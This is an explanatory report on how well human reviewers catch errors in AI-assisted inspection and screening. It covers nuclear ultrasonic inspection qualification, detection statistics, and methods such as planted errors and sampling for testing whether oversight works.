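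The order of the stages matters because, if people and software had been tested together, a sharp-eyed examiner could have caught a flaw that the AI missed. A good result would then have shown that the team performed well in that test, but not that another examiner could safely skip the unflagged data.

After qualification, the developers froze the model, so it always gives the same output for the same data. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI said that qualification would otherwise be "impossible", because the plant would soon be using a different model from the one that passed. However, a frozen model can't be improved by retraining. The retraining that cut the flags from 5% to 2% in the American trial would have invalidated a qualification. ENIQ suggests a compromise in which a second copy of the model keeps learning from new inspections, but nobody uses its results until a revised version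 has been qualified.

A frozen model can still perform worse if the data change, for instance because the plant uses a different probe set-up. ENIQ recommends watching the rate of false flags for early signs of this. Sound metal is much more common than cracked metal, so a rise in false flags will probably appear before anyone notices a missed crack. EPRI's earlier tests are consistent with this advice. The model flagged 13% of the data from a plant whose set-up was rare in the training data, though it still flagged every flawed area.

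The Ringhals analysts were responsible for all the data while they were reading all of it. Once they trusted the AI, after several days, they could still open the unflagged data, but that does not mean anyone did. Similarly, a hiring manager may be able to open every candidate's answers but read only a few.

Several days of agreement is weak evidence that the AI misses nothing. Real flaws are rare, and agreement on sound metal shows only that the analysts found no extra flaws there. EPRI's account does not include the number of flaws found in the two inspections. The blind test is better evidence because it contained known flaws and the AI found all of them.

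Most public information about Ringhals comes from organisations with an interest in its success. EPRI co-developed the tool, published the fullest account and supplied the test pieces, because Ringhals had none. The Swedish centre reviewed the pieces before accepting them, so its approval is more reassuring than the developers' praise.

### What American regulators accept

American rules also rely on tests. According to an August 2026 article in EPRI Journal, inspectors had failed to detect flaws that led to leaks, and regulators nearly forced plants to shut down until they repaired or replaced the parts. In response, EPRI, the NRC and a group of reactor owners set up a training and testing programme. The NRC later wanted formal rules for every plant.

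Those rules are now in the inspection code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). An NRC report calls them a "revolutionary change" because they replaced detailed inspection instructions with a test of whether the equipment, procedure and people can find flaws. According to an EPRI report on ultrasonic inspectors, a separate part of the code covers their training and certification, and the NRC adds its own conditions.

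For steam generator tubes, American plants already use automated analysis, sometimes in place of a human reader. For ultrasonic inspection, EPRI said in February 2025 that inspection companies could now write AI-assisted procedures and submit them for qualification under the ASME code. Its proposed test resembles the Swedish one:

1. Inspectors collect the data in the usual way.
2. The frozen model flags the areas for review.
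3. The qualification body checks whether the model has flagged every flaw. If it has missed any, the test ends in failure.
4. The candidate reviews only the flagged areas and has to meet the normal standards for detection and false calls.

This is stricter than Ringhals in that the candidate cannot look at the unflagged data. An analyst using the tool to save time would also look only at the flagged data.

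The NRC was still preparing for such applications in 2025. Hall and Bales (2025) told state officials in *NRC and Artificial Intelligence* that AI uses in regulated areas were "coming soon". According to slides on the NRC's machine-learning research, the research will inform decisions on changes to the code and on "relief requests", in which a plant operator asks permission to depart from the code.

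Seven of the 17 presentations on the first day of the NRC's annual meeting with the industry on inspection methods, in January 2026, were about AI, according to the agenda (NRC, 2026). Industry speakers covered reactor-head inspections, human factors, manual ultrasonic testing and a qualification protocol. Two national laboratories presented research for the NRC, and NRC staff then gave their views on putting AI into practice. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists the industry's presentation on the protocol as "AI Qualification Protocol Development", which suggests that the protocol was unfinished.

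Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) continues to test commercial tools independently for the NRC. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) wrote that machine learning was nearly able to pass the American test for reactor heads. They had tested a different Trueflaw model, designed for welds between dissimilar metals. Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a later version found every flaw but raised more false flags. At that point, PNNL had not yet evaluated the models for reactor heads.

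PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (June 2026) describes the laboratory as still evaluating an AI tool that flags ultrasonic data for inspectors. No American nuclear plant appears to have used AI to select the data in a legally required ultrasonic inspection. The code allows this if a qualified inspector makes the decisions.

### What an inspection without people would need

Fully automated analysis would need "substantial additional evidence and regulatory changes", according to EPRI Journal. ENIQ would require the model to qualify in detecting, locating, describing and measuring flaws. A screening tool mainly has to qualify in detecting and locating flaws, because a person describes and measures them.

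Describing a flaw is harder than detecting it. More than half of the flags in the American trial came from welds and mechanical marks, which an inspector had to identify. Without an inspector, the software would have to dismiss these signals itself, and it could then dismiss a crack that looked similar. A model tuned to flag anything suspicious avoids this problem by leaving the difficult cases to an inspector. EPRI's mock qualification shows how much the current tool depends on inspectors. It flagged every flawed area, but also between 13% and 59% of the data. Much of this high rate is explained by the test pieces, which contained far more flaws than a real reactor head, but passing the qualification still would not show that the software could tell a crack from a weld.

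Elen and colleagues mention a potential shortage of certified analysts, which gives the industry a reason to automate more of the analysts' work. They also say that current research concentrates on assisting analysts instead of replacing them.

The US Air Force has taken a similar approach to inspecting aircraft. Its research laboratory developed software that guides inspectors to the data that needs their judgement and leaves them some of the interpretation. Lindgren argues in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* that AI used to manage aircraft safety must meet a high, measured standard of capability.

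### Four hours to check a rail

A reactor is shut down during the inspection, so staff can resolve each indication before it restarts. A railway has less time because trains may be waiting to use the track. American railways search for cracks inside rails with ultrasonic test vehicles, and federal rules set how quickly someone must check what the equipment finds.

Under a rule that the Federal Railroad Administration adopted in 2014, a track owner that learns of an indication of a listed defect has four hours to verify it. If the indication suggests one of the more dangerous defects, the owner must verify it immediately. The test operator must have training and written authority to interpret the equipment's responses. After verification, a designated, qualified person decides whether the track can stay in use. Even then, trains cannot run over the rail until the owner repairs or replaces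 it or starts the prescribed precautions, such as a lower speed limit. Separate rules apply when a vehicle tests continuously and analysts study the data afterwards.

Under the railway rule, one person establishes whether the crack is real, and a person with authority over the track decides what to do about it. Even a false flag can send someone out to the rail, so AI that raised many more flags could leave the owner with more checks than its staff could complete within the four-hour deadline.

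### Signing for work that software has analysed

Inspection analysts are certified in a particular method, but they are not necessarily licensed engineers. An analyst may conclude that a signal is a crack of a certain depth. Whether the part can safely stay in service is an engineering question, which may require calculating how fast the crack will grow. In the United States, if the law requires a licensed engineer to sign that assessment, the engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. Many engineers employed by industrial companies are exempt from licensing, so this requirement does not cover every decision.

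The model law written by the national council of American licensing boards defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) expects the engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion. Reviewing completed documents without having been involved in developing them is not enough.

In an example from NSPE's ethics board, an engineer used AI to draft design documents and gave them only a cursory review. The client found dimensions that did not line up and missing safety features. The board did not object to AI drafting as such, but it found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. The American Society of Civil Engineers likewise says that AI cannot be held accountable or replace an engineer's professional judgement. In *AI Adoption Can Strengthen NDT Engineering Discipline*,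 a guest column for the inspection society ASNT, Tsipursky similarly argues that greater efficiency does not justify weaker traceability, qualification or expert judgement.

The engineer doesn't have to read four miles of data, because engineers have always relied on measurements and calculations that other people or computers produced. But an engineer who signs an assessment based on AI-screened data should at least know what the model was qualified to find, whether the plant's equipment matches the test conditions, and who reviewed the flags. They also need the authority to order a full reading if something looks wrong.

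Responsible charge differs from meaningful human involvement in data protection law in how it treats design work. The UK regulator's draft guidance says that designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions, so an employer cannot rely on the care it took in setting up a hiring tool. An engineer's duty includes directing the work from the start, and choosing the inspection method and setting its limits can count towards it. The engineer must still judge the result, because the signature covers the conclusion as well as the method.

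## How well do inspectors and software catch each other's errors?

Inspectors and software can each find flaws that the other misses, but using both does not guarantee that they will catch each other's errors. In a German experiment, trainee inspectors accepted about half of the errors that a researcher had planted in what they thought was software output, and most of the trainees also changed correct results. Nuclear analysts working without AI have also missed cracks, even when the signal was visible in the recorded data.

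### Probability of detection and false calls

Engineers measure the reliability of an inspection by its probability of detection, the chance that it finds a flaw of a given size. This is recall, worked out separately for each size. Large flaws are easier to find than small ones, so the result is a rising curve. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory fitted such curves to tests on steam generator tubes, and one of the formulas they used was the logistic curve:

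probability of detection = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × depth)))

Depth is the percentage of the tube wall that the crack has penetrated. Researchers choose a and b to fit the test results. The table uses invented values, with b = 0.08 in both rows. Lowering the software's threshold raises a from −3 to −2.

| | No crack | 20% deep | 40% deep | 60% deep | 80% deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 5% | 20% | 55% | 86% | 97% |
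| Lower threshold | 12% | 40% | 77% | 94% | 99% |

The curve stays above zero even where there is no crack. Its value there is the chance of a false call, the inspectors' term for reporting a flaw in sound metal. In this example, the lower threshold doubles the chance of finding a shallow crack but more than doubles the false calls.

A single detection rate does not show this curve. With the higher threshold, the same software would find 97% of the cracks in a test with only deep cracks and 20% in a test with only shallow ones, so a buyer needs to know which flaws were in the test.

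### A commercial model and 40 flaws

In June 2025, Elen and colleagues presented a test of the Trueflaw model for welds between dissimilar metals. They used mock-ups with known flaws, mostly cracks produced by repeated heating and cooling. They recorded the data by the same procedure as the model's training data, which should have helped the model. A senior inspector then compared each of the model's marks with the real flaws.

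The model found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Its precision was 0.44, meaning that 44% of its calls were correct, so it made about 84 calls, of which about 47 were false.

A reviewer would therefore have about 84 marks to judge, and probably more, because the researchers did not count repeated marks. In one example, the model made six marks for two flaws. Two counted as detections, three marked parts of a crack the model had already found, and one had a size of zero. The researchers knew where the cracks were, but an inspector at a power plant would have to work out that four of the marks belonged to one crack.

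Elen and colleagues also reported a false-call probability of 44%, which matches the precision of 0.44 only by coincidence. That precision means that 56% of the model's calls were false. A false-call probability measures how often an inspection reports flaws where there are none. The Argonne researchers, for example, divided the number of false calls by the number of unflawed sections. By that definition, 47 false calls and a rate of 44% would imply about 107 unflawed sections, although Elen and colleagues may have counted differently.

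The distinction matters because real pipework has far fewer cracks than a mock-up. Suppose the model examined the same 40 flaws among ten times as many unflawed sections. Its false-call probability would still be 44%, but it would make about 470 false calls, and its precision would drop to about 7%.

Forty flaws are also too few to settle how reliable the model is. The researchers gave a 95% confidence range of 81% to 99% for its detection rate. The newer version found every flaw, but by the rule of thumb for samples with no failures, it could still miss up to about 7% of similar ones. Elen does not say how many more false calls the newer version made. It may be better at recognising cracks, or it may just flag more of everything, as software does at a lower threshold.

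### Damage that the software was not set up to find

In the same presentation, Elen and colleagues reported a more worrying result from experimental models. They trained one model on saw cuts in a flat steel plate and then tested it on images of a section of pipe. It missed the crack in all 128 images that contained one. Its accuracy was still 73%, because it made no false calls on the 352 images without a crack.

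A model trained on the same plate recognised 262 of the 270 images that contained a flaw in another pipe section, and made no false calls. The second pipe contained some saw cuts as well as cracks, which may have helped. Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli (2024), in *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects*, also found that a model was less accurate when flaws were small or inside the weld. Software that passes a test on one set of flaws may therefore fail on another.

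Older software has a similar weakness, for a different reason. The Argonne researchers tested a rule-based program for the NRC and finished their report in 2012, which was published in 2016. Their mock-up steam generator had 400 tubes and about 310 flaws, many of them cracks grown in a laboratory. About half of the flaws went more than 80% of the way through the tube wall, so the test estimated performance on deep flaws better than on shallow ones.

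The eleven teams in the NRC's earlier test had already analysed data from the same mock-up, which allowed a comparison between people and software. The researchers tried the program with different sets of rules. At the plates that support the tubes, they got these results:

| Rules used | Flaws missed | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Several overlapping rules | 12 | 93 |
| One standard rule | 23 | 49 |

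With the extra rules, the program found 11 more flaws and made 44 more false calls, or four for each additional flaw, though some of those calls may have been duplicates. It generally detected more than the human teams combined when it used the extra rules, and less when it used the single rule, but the differences were small compared with the variation between teams. On the open lengths of tube, the program did better than the combined teams and came close to an expert, who had not worked entirely blind.

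The researchers concluded that the software could match or beat people if the plant tolerated more false calls. The industry's general qualification test gave suppliers little reason to avoid false calls, because they did not affect the result. Software had to show a probability of detection of at least 80%, with 90% confidence, for every category of flaw. A supplier could therefore pass with software that left the reviewer many false calls to check, although an individual plant could take them into account.

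On the open lengths of tube, nearly all the flaws that the program missed despite fairly strong signals were cases of intergranular attack, corrosion that spreads along the boundaries between the metal's grains. The signals did not have the shape that the program's rules required, so it could reject a signal that a person would have noticed on the screen.

The NRC warned about new kinds of damage, which are a particular risk if the data used to set up such a program contain no examples of them. The researchers recommended keeping some manual analysis, especially if software replaces both analysts. That analysis also has to include data the software did not flag. Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples, but the model trained on saw cuts shows that the warning about new kinds of damage still applies.

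### Trainees who checked a list of results

*Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) tested how well people correct software when they have all the data. Bertović recruited 70 trainee inspectors and analysed the results of 68. Each received seven images of welds with 36 indications in total, plus completed reports that supposedly came from software. The trainees had to check whether the software had found every indication and measured it correctly.

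Bertović had in fact prepared the reports herself and planted seven errors in them.

| Planted error | Number planted | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Indication missing from the report | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 |

On average, the trainees accepted 3.8 of the seven errors, and all accepted at least one. They also rejected correct results. About 71% changed at least one correct size, and about 15% misjudged whether a correctly reported indication was there.

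The supposed software had found 91% of the indications, and the trainees' review raised this to 94%. But their review also lowered the share of indications with the correct size from 94% to 86%. Size helps to determine how serious a flaw is.

Incomplete checking explains some of the accepted errors. Of the 44 trainees for whom Bertović had usable screen recordings, about 57% zoomed in on every indication and only 39% measured every one, although their instructions required it. Those who accepted two or three of the missing indications zoomed in and measured less often than the others.

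Bertović told half of the trainees that the software was "almost always correct" and warned the other half that it was not always correct, but the two groups rated its performance about the same. Seeing the software fail seems to have mattered more than the warning. Trainees who spotted their first error early accepted an average of 2.9 errors, compared with 4.1 for those who spotted one later. Those who spotted one early may have been more careful from the start, but Bertović also cites earlier experiments in which people checked more thoroughly after seeing an automated aid fail during training. She recommends including such failures in inspectors' training and explaining why they might happen.

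The experiment has several weaknesses. No group did the same task without the software's reports, so it cannot show how many errors the trainees would have missed anyway. The trainees had no previous experience of evaluating data. About 18% of the reported results were wrong, which is a lot for software that a plant would rely on. Reviewers who are allowed to change correct measurements can make them worse, but the trainees may not have changed correct sizes out of distrust. Bertović suspects that some misunderstood the measuring rule or made mistakes with the spreadsheet.

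In a related experiment, Bertović asked 55 people, mostly trainees, to check ultrasonic results that supposedly came from another inspector. They found more indications than those results listed and removed false alarms, so a second reading can help. But the images and planted errors differed between the two experiments, so the results do not show that people check a colleague more carefully than they check software.

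### Cracks that analysts missed on their own

During a 2012 inspection of the reactor head at the American nuclear plant Shearon Harris, analysts missed an indication 0.26 inches (about 7 mm) in size, according to Sanquist and Harrison (2021) in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*. A review of the ultrasonic data found it in May 2013. The recording contained the signal, and the inspection procedure had passed a test showing that it could reveal such flaws.

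Nobody had independently reviewed the data. A root-cause analysis concluded that the indication was hard to detect and that the plant could have done little directly to prevent the mistake. The NRC's inspectors noted that the analysts had worked long hours in a cramped, noisy place with distractions, which may have contributed.

In November 2018, inspectors discovered a leak in the reactor head at another American plant, Palisades. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) describes how the crack responsible had gone uncorrected through eight ultrasonic inspections in 11 years. Analysts had seen the signal but attributed it to the shape of the metal, partly because their training had concentrated on cracks that start on the outside of the tube, and this one was on the inside. They also compared each recording only with the previous one, so they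 did not see how much the crack had grown.

AI might have helped more at Shearon Harris than at Palisades. A flag can draw attention to a signal that a tired analyst has overlooked. It is less useful if the analyst has already seen the signal and attributed it to something harmless, as with the fan blade whose inspection record said "paint".

Sanquist and Harrison propose several remedies:

- Two analysts read the same data separately and compare results only when both have finished. One inspection company already does this routinely.
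- Analysts work in a separate, quiet room that only essential staff can enter.
- They practise on samples or simulators that tell them whether they were right.
- They take breaks during long tasks, and any change of shift moves them later in the day, for example from mornings to afternoons.
- They finish each set of data without interruption. One specialist said he started again from the beginning if anyone interrupted him.

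Sanquist and colleagues also discuss comparing new data with all the earlier inspections, which could have exposed the growth of the crack at Palisades.

These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is indirect. Sanquist and Harrison based them on the two incidents, interviews with seven specialists and research on doctors who read medical images. They did not test whether the proposals helped analysts at a power plant find more cracks. The medical research suggests that experience alone is not enough. In one early study they cite, experienced radiologists missed 30% of the abnormal chest X-rays and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time.

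AI could reduce analysts' fatigue by giving them less to read, but it might also give them less practice in recognising normal metal and unusual damage. Bertović's 2025 talk *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing* lists loss of skill among the main challenges of introducing AI into inspection.

### The reviewer who sees only flagged data

Bertović's trainees found, on average, 1.25 of the three indications missing from the software's report. They had the complete images, and would have found none if they had seen only the places the software marked.

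The difference can be calculated. If S is the software's probability of detecting a flaw and H is the analyst's, and each reads all the data independently, then

chance that at least one finds the flaw = 1 − (1 − S) × (1 − H)

If the analyst sees only the flags and correctly accepts a share K of the real flaws among them, then

chance that the flaw gets through the review = S × K

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and the software finds 92.5% of them, as in the test of the commercial model. An analyst who reads everything finds 90%, and an analyst who reviews only the software's flags correctly accepts 95% of the real flaws among them. All the figures except the 92.5% are invented.

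| Arrangement | Flaws missed |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 75 |
| Analyst alone, reading everything | 100 |
| Both read everything, with unrelated errors | About 8 |
| Both read everything, and the analyst misses half of what the software misses | About 38 |
| Analyst sees only the flags | About 121 |

The third row is optimistic because people and software both tend to miss small flaws, so their errors are probably related. It also assumes that nobody later dismisses a flaw that either of them found. Even so, two full readings miss far fewer flaws than a review of the flags alone.

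With these figures, adding software makes the inspection worse if the analyst then reads only what the software flags. To match the analyst working alone, the software would have to find about 94.7% of the flaws, because the reviewer will wrongly dismiss some of those it finds. That requirement would be lower if the reviewer were better or the analyst working alone were tired. This is why the qualification at Ringhals tested the software by itself first. Which flaws the software finds also matters, because its average probability of detection could be high but still be poor for the cracks most likely to cause a leak before the next inspection.

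## How can an organisation tell whether its human review works, and when could it do without it?

An organisation can tell whether its review works by giving reviewers cases whose right answer it already knows. Software usually records figures such as how often reviewers disagree with a flag and how long they take. These can help identify a review that is clearly failing, but they aren't enough to establish that one is working. Before removing the reviewer, the organisation also needs to know how the software would perform alone.

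The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends many of these checks in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It wrote the list for those institutions to assess themselves and does not treat it as a test of legal compliance. Most of the list would also suit a bank or an employer.

### Why the override rate says so little

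The override rate is the share of the software's results that reviewers change. A reviewer who overrides only 2% of flags may have an excellent model or may be approving almost everything unread. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises questions about how independently the officers judged, but the rate alone is not enough to tell.

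The reason is that the override rate mixes three things:

override rate = (w × c) + (1 − w) × d

Here w is the share of flags that are wrong, c is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer corrects, and d is the share of correct flags that the reviewer wrongly overrides. An organisation that records only the override rate cannot work out w, c or d from it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, distinguishes "corrective" overrides from "detrimental" ones, and following good advice from following bad advice. The researchers could make these distinctions only because they had experts' answers for every case.

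An organisation that has measured the software's error rate can at least spot a reviewer who accepts every flag. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, says that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". But an override rate that matches the error rate doesn't show that the reviewer is overriding the right flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong and a reviewer overrides 100 flags at random. The two rates match, but the reviewer has corrected only about 10 wrong flags and overridden about 90 correct ones.

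### Planted errors

A planted error is a case the organisation puts in the reviewer's queue with a result it knows is wrong. The share the reviewer catches estimates c, which the override rate does not provide. The invented figures below describe two reviewers who each override 20 of 1,000 real flags and receive 50 planted errors.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real flags overridden | 20 | 20 |
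| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Estimated wrong flags among the 1,000 | About 22 | About 200 |
| Estimated wrong flags accepted | About 2 | About 180 |

Reviewer A is attentive and has a good model. Reviewer B has a poor model and is missing most of its mistakes. These estimates assume that neither reviewer ever overrides a correct flag. If they sometimes do, the organisation can also plant correct flags, measure the share that each reviewer overrides (d), and use w = (override rate − d) / (c − d).

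Airports have done something similar for years. Their X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who caught more of them also did better in covert tests, in which the airport sent people through with real prohibited items. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in an officer's score on the planted images. This is good evidence that planted errors measure a real skill.

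They need a lot of them, though. An officer had to see about 100 images before the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences between them. That is enough for a rough comparison of groups. Before sending someone for retraining, an employer should want at least 0.8. If r is the reliability of a test, a test k times as long has a reliability of

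(k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

so doubling the 100 images would raise the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. An analyst who reads 40 alerts a day, 3% of them planted, would take about 83 working days to see 100 planted errors. A team of ten would see that many in less than two weeks, so a bank can assess its review process long before it can fairly assess one analyst.

Planted errors can also be too easy. By the end of the four years, officers were catching more than 90% of the images, which left little difference between the scores of good and average officers. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images. They found only 79% of the real items in the covert tests. The system also did not record false alarms, so an officer who suspected every bag would have had a perfect score. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images and continuing the covert tests.

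To test its reviewers, a bank could plant an old false alarm with its outcome removed, an employer could give a strong application a red mark, and inspectors could insert the recorded signal of a known crack. Each organisation would have to remove its test cases before they led to a report on an invented customer or a repair to sound metal. The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only if they don't affect real people. The organisation should also leave some known cases unflagged, as Bertović did with her trainees, because correcting a wrong flag and noticing a missing one are different tasks.

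### Time, agreement and appeals

Time per case is most useful for showing that a proper review could not have happened. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases, L is the time that a proper review of one case takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. The bank with 10,890 flags needs 908 hours if each takes five minutes. If its analysts have only 480 hours, they have an average of 2.6 minutes per flag, and something has to give. A long average does not show that anyone was careful, since a file can stay open while the analyst makes coffee. The spread is more informative than the average, because a few long cases can hide hundreds that took four seconds.

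Growth in volume can make a failing review look better. Suppose reviewers get 1,000 results, 50 of them wrong, and catch 40 of the errors. Then the volume and the number of errors double, and the reviewers, now rushed, catch only 60% of errors instead of 80%. They catch 60 and miss 40. A manager who counts corrections sees a 50% increase, even though missed errors have quadrupled.

Another check is to give the same case to two reviewers who cannot see each other's decisions. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, agreement may only mean that one followed the other. Even independent reviewers agree a lot by chance. Two analysts who each uphold a random 95% of flags without reading any will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

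kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the analysts agree on 96% of flags, kappa is about 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement is a clear sign that the outcome depends on who reads the file. Two people can also agree because they share the same mistaken belief, so high agreement is only mildly reassuring. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) found that recruiters' screening scores did not predict which interviewed applicants would be hired. Two recruiters could agree perfectly on scores like these without being able to tell who would be hired.

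Successful appeals reveal some errors, but the people who appeal may not be representative of everyone affected. If an employer rejects 1,000 people, 20 appeal and 10 succeed, at least 1% of the rejections were wrong. The 980 rejections that nobody appealed could include 10 more mistakes or 500. Since a low number of appeals proves little, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also testing whether people can use the appeals process, how long it takes, and whether the same mistakes recur. Someone other than the original reviewer should re-examine the case. Appeals don't help find missed fraud, because a fraudster whose payment went through has no reason to appeal.

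### Results by group

An organisation should measure results for each demographic group before and after the review, as Kaya and Bogers did at Jobindex, to see whether the software or the reviewer created a gap. Selection rates are easy to compare but do not show which candidates were suitable. Planted errors can help provide that information.

Suppose the software wrongly rejects 100 suitable applicants under 40 and 100 over 40. Reviewers reinstate 80 of the younger applicants and 60 of the older ones. That leaves 20 younger and 40 older applicants wrongly rejected, even though the software treated the two groups alike. The employer could detect such a difference by giving reviewers equally strong applications, all wrongly marked red, and varying only the applicant's apparent age.

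It would need many planted errors. With 50 per group, the 95% range for that 20-point difference runs from about 2 to 38 points. A small employer is unlikely to get a clear answer and may do better to pool results with other customers of the same supplier.

### Checking the cases nobody flagged

None of the measures so far will find many of the software's missed cases if reviewers see only flags. The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged cases. How well this works depends on a simple product:

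expected number of missed cases in the sample = sample size × share of unflagged cases that were missed

In the example of the million payments, 100 frauds remain among the 989,110 unflagged payments. Reading a random sample of 3,000 would take 250 hours, and the bank would learn almost nothing from it, because such a sample would contain 0.3 frauds on average and would have about a 74% chance of containing none.

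An employer can estimate how many suitable candidates it rejects from a much smaller sample than the bank needs to estimate missed fraud. If 10% of rejected candidates are suitable, a sample of 300 would contain about 30, and the employer could estimate the true share at between 7% and 13%. Reviewing the sample at five minutes per candidate would take 25 hours. For its sample to contain about 30 missed frauds, the bank would have to review about 297,000 payments, which would take almost 25,000 hours at the same pace.

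The bank should therefore look where missed frauds are most likely. If 40 of the 100 are among the 10,000 payments that scored just below the threshold, a sample of 3,000 from that band should contain about 12. The sample would miss the other 60, but many of their victims will contact the bank. Money laundering has no victim who reports a loss in this way, so a bank has to spread part of its sample more widely and accept that it will find little.

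For an employer, the difficulty is recognising a suitable candidate. Even *Hiring as Exploration* had outcome data only for people who had been interviewed. Recruiters' scores did not predict that outcome, so rereading 300 rejected files may provide little evidence of whether the rejections were right. A better test is to interview a random sample of rejected candidates without telling the interviewer which ones they are.

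Random sampling is weakest in engineering. If the unflagged data contains a single crack, an analyst who reads a random tenth of that data has a one in ten chance of seeing it, and a missed crack may go unnoticed until the metal leaks. Testing the software on known flaws is more useful. By the 3/n rule of thumb, finding all 30 of 30 known flaws is good evidence of a detection rate of at least 90%, but only for flaws like those in the test. Analysts still need to do occasional full readings to look for anything else.

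| Field | Missed cases in a random sample | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | About 30 in 300 rejected candidates | Random sample, with interviews |
| Payment fraud | About 0.3 in 3,000 unflagged payments | Sample just below the threshold, plus customers' reports |
| Engineering inspection | A 10% chance of seeing a single missed crack in a tenth of the data | Known flaws, plus occasional full readings |

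The EDPS gives sampling 10% of decision records as an example and wants both positive and negative outcomes included. A fixed percentage is a poor guide, because 10% would mean 100,000 payments for the bank but only 20 files for an employer with 200 applicants. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling normally finds errors after the harm has happened and does nothing for people whose cases are not sampled.

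Reviewing cases the AI did not flag can help more than improving the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the checking of payments in the main US food assistance programme. With an AI that caught every error it was capable of detecting, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 27, because there were some types of error the AI could not detect at all.

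### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A popular proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number seen first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested the effect of timing by asking 312 participants to estimate quantities. Those who saw a misleading number before the relevant information gave estimates about halfway between that number and the true value. Those who saw it afterwards were still influenced by it, but less, and their estimates were about two thirds of the way to the true value.

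Recording a first judgement also allows the organisation to measure reliance directly:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (AI's answer − first judgement)

If a recruiter gives a candidate 60, sees that the AI gave 80, and settles on 70, the recruiter has given the AI's score a weight of 0.5. A weight near 1 in case after case suggests the recruiter is adopting the AI's score.

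*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used judgements experts made without AI to find cases where AI did harm. The study asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure did not make these cases more frequent, but it made the errors larger. An override rate would not have revealed these cases, because the experts had agreed with the AI.

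It is less certain whether judging first leads to better decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better than those who judged first, by about nine points.

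The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's detailed results (its abstract gives 90%), which probably explains why having doctors judge first did not help. Anchoring on an AI's answer is harmful when that answer is wrong, and this AI was usually better than the doctors. The test was also flawed, because doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the AI, which seems to have copied some of them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A bank that wants independent opinions from its reviewer and its AI has to hide the AI's answer from the reviewer and the reviewer's answer from the AI.

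*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) argues that combining independent judgements will on average beat either one alone. A simple average does this only if the two are similarly accurate. If the AI and the person each have a typical error of 10 points, and their errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of about 7. If the person's typical error is 20, the average's is about 11, which is worse than the AI alone. Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's result is therefore most useful where they are roughly as accurate as the software and make different mistakes. Elsewhere, an organisation could still require this for a sample of cases, to measure reviewers' reliance on the AI without slowing down every decision.

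### Hidden scores, explanations and workload

An organisation can hide the score completely from some reviewers and compare their decisions with those of reviewers who see it. One experiment in *Better Together* is a good model. Every candidate took an AI-led interview, but only a randomly chosen group of recruiters saw the resulting report. The managers who later interviewed the candidates did not see the reports or know what the experiment was testing, so the AI's opinion could not influence the judgements used to measure its usefulness. Each organisation should run its own comparison, since seeing the score seemed to reduce accuracy in one of the experiments with fraud analysts and raise it in the other.

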